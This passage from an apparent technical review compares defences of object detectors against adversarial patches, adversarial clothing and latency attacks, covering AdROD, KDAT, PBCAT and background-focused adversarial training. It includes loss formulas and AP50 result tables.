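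The search for patches probably stopped too early, although they attribute the fall to the difficulty of finding one patch that fools many detectors at once. Ten detectors represent AdROD's average behaviour better than two, so a well-run attack using ten should not be weaker than a patch made without any knowledge of AdROD. The patches made with ten detectors fooled even the original detector only 22.2 per cent of the time, compared with 72.8 per cent for the ordinary patch. A better attack might well exceed 25.7 per cent.

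A second attack was also designed to make the generated detectors agree, so that AdROD-I would not flag the hidden object, but it did no better. AdROD-II's tracker is another possible target, because it cannot detect the disappearance of an object that the detector never found. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running the generated detectors periodically as a precaution.

### Learning from the original detector

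KDAT needs no extra computation at run time. It makes two copies of a trained detector, a teacher whose weights stay frozen and a student that continues training. The teacher receives clean images, while the student receives both the clean images and versions with patches. For most of its losses, KDAT compares a quantity $h$ inside the two networks:

$$L_h = B\,|h_S(x) - h_T(x)|_p + \frac{A}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |h_S(x'_j) - h_T(x)|_p.$$

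The subscripts $S$ and $T$ stand for student and teacher, $x$ is the clean image, and $x'_1, \dots, x'_n$ are patched versions of it. The weights $B$ and $A$ set the balance between clean and attacked images. KDAT combines four losses:

- The detection loss is the detector's ordinary loss against the true labels, with separate weights for clean and patched images.
- The feature loss compares processed feature maps. For patched images, the teacher receives the image with a black shape in place of the patch, so the student learns to ignore that area and not to guess what lies behind it.
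- The class loss compares the class probabilities of boxes that cover the same area.
- The last loss depends on the type of detector. In Faster R-CNN it compares the scores for whether a region contains any object, and in DETR, a transformer-based detector, it compares the internal representations from which DETR predicts objects.

In KDAT, if the student outperforms the teacher on a clean image, the student's own features replace the teacher's as the target. Kira and colleagues' anchor for place recognition works similarly, but KDAT compares the two networks at several points. Fine-tuning on COCO used only 200 clean images and their patched versions.

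The table gives AP50 on COCO, first on clean images and then on patched ones. Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues trained the defences on DPatch but not on the other two attacks.

| Detector and patch attack | Undefended | Adversarial training | KDAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, DPatch | 58.9 / 35.2 | 57.9 / 47.0 | 61.3 / 50.1 |
| DETR, Google patch | 54.8 / 31.0 | 57.2 / 41.0 | 57.9 / 43.5 |
| DETR, masked PGD | 53.4 / 32.7 | 52.3 / 40.3 | 55.9 / 43.5 |
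| Faster R-CNN, DPatch | 48.3 / 22.9 | 35.1 / 28.5 | 50.6 / 34.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, Google patch | 51.9 / 16.4 | 30.8 / 20.1 | 50.1 / 31.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, masked PGD | 49.6 / 22.3 | 38.3 / 32.6 | 52.0 / 34.3 |

Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues summarise these results as gains of 10 to 15 points under attack and 2 to 4 points on clean images. The first range matches the table. The clean gains were 2.3 to 3.1 points in five of the six comparisons, but Faster R-CNN lost 1.8 points on the images for the Google patch. Adversarial training lowered Faster R-CNN's clean score by 11 to 21 points on the same images, so even defences against patches can greatly reduce clean accuracy.

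The test set also favours KDAT because it includes only images on which the attack had already fooled the undefended detector, which makes that detector's scores under attack unusually low. The clean scores come from the same images, so they may not represent COCO as a whole. On photographs of shop products with real printed patches, KDAT raised AP50 under attack from 56.8 to 78.8 but lowered clean AP50 from 96.9 to 95.6.

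KDAT was weakest when Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues made new patches against the finished detectors. A successful attack on Faster R-CNN took 351 steps on average instead of 325, an increase of 8 per cent. For DETR, the increase was 10 per cent. KDAT therefore handles patches made for the original detector, but an attacker with access to the new weights needs only slightly more computation to defeat it.

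### Why patches cost less clean accuracy

A patch replaces some pixels completely and leaves the others alone. If $M$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and $P$ is the patch's content, the attacked image is

$$x_{\text{adv}} = M \odot P + (1-M)\odot x.$$

An artificial problem from Tsipras and colleagues shows why clean accuracy depends heavily on whether an attack leaves most pixels alone. A majority vote of the signs of the problem's 100 weak features is right about 99 per cent of the time. This falls to about 92 per cent if an attacker can replace any five features, much as a patch would, and to under 1 per cent if the attacker can shift all 100 by 0.6.

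A detector can therefore resist a patch by limiting the influence of any one area while using fine detail everywhere else. To resist a whole-image attack, it has to rely less on fragile detail throughout the image, even when the image is clean. AdROD and KDAT lose little clean accuracy, but that is weak evidence about this harder problem, because Wu and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who can change every pixel, and Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues tested only patches. Comparing either method with MTD or Li and colleagues' recipe would require testing it with fine-stepped PGD.

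Robustness to small patches does not even extend to clothing covered with an adversarial pattern. *PBCAT* compares several defences for Faster R-CNN on images of people from the Inria photographs and a set of computer-rendered scenes. SAC, which finds and removes patches, represents the defences without adversarial training. All figures are AP50.

| Defence | Inria, clean | Inria, patch | Rendered, clean | Rendered, AdvTexture clothing | Rendered, AdvCaT clothing |
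|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 57.1 | 85.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Li and colleagues' recipe | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

SAC does not reduce clean accuracy on Inria, but it gives no useful protection against adversarial clothing. PBCAT trains on both patches and whole-image changes, with a perturbation budget of 4 for the latter. It divides each patch into 64 squares and keeps the half where changes would affect the loss most. Training on patches alone gave an AP50 of 1.6 against AdvTexture. Adding the whole-image changes raised this to 24.9, and selecting the squares raised it much further.

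PBCAT lowers clean accuracy by only 0.8 points on Inria, where finding people in the photographs is an easy test. Li and colleagues' recipe lowers it by only 0.3 points there, but lowered it by 12.9 on COCO with the same type of detector and backbone. On the rendered people, both methods scored 6.1 points higher than the undefended detector. Fujii and colleagues also found that adversarial training can help when test images look different from the training photographs.

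### Latency attacks

The attacker's aim can also affect how much clean accuracy a defense loses. A latency attack slows a detector by making it report thousands of false objects. Non-maximum suppression compares boxes in pairs, so beyond a certain number, doubling the boxes roughly quadruples its running time. *Can't Slow Me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defends against this with adversarial training that concentrates on the background, where false objects are easiest to create. The attack used in training raises the loss for whether a box contains an object, because raising this loss has effects that closely resemble those of a latency attack.

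The table gives AP for YOLOv5s, a small one-stage detector, first on clean images and then under the Phantom Sponge latency attack. BDD is a dataset of driving scenes.

| Dataset | Standard training | MTD | Background-focused training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 73.3 / 7.5 | 57.7 / 54.7 | 68.9 / 61.3 |
| COCO | 51.3 / 8.8 | 40.5 / 36.8 | 43.6 / 36.9 |
| BDD | 50.7 / 7.6 | 34.0 / 24.7 | 34.6 / 25.1 |

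On VOC, clean accuracy drops by 4.4 points, compared with 15.6 for MTD. Concentrating the attack on the background probably lets the detector keep more of the fine detail it uses to recognise objects. The advantage over MTD shrinks to 3.1 points on COCO and almost disappears on BDD. BDD's objects are mostly small, so background covers most of each image, and attacking it may differ little from attacking the whole image.

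The defence also brought the speed of an attacked detector back up from 13 to 43 frames per second on a small on-board computer. These results are for attacks that add false objects. A detector trained this way is less likely to resist attacks that hide or mislabel real objects, so its 4.4-point loss of clean accuracy on VOC isn't directly comparable with the 10.7-point loss of Li and colleagues' Faster R-CNN.
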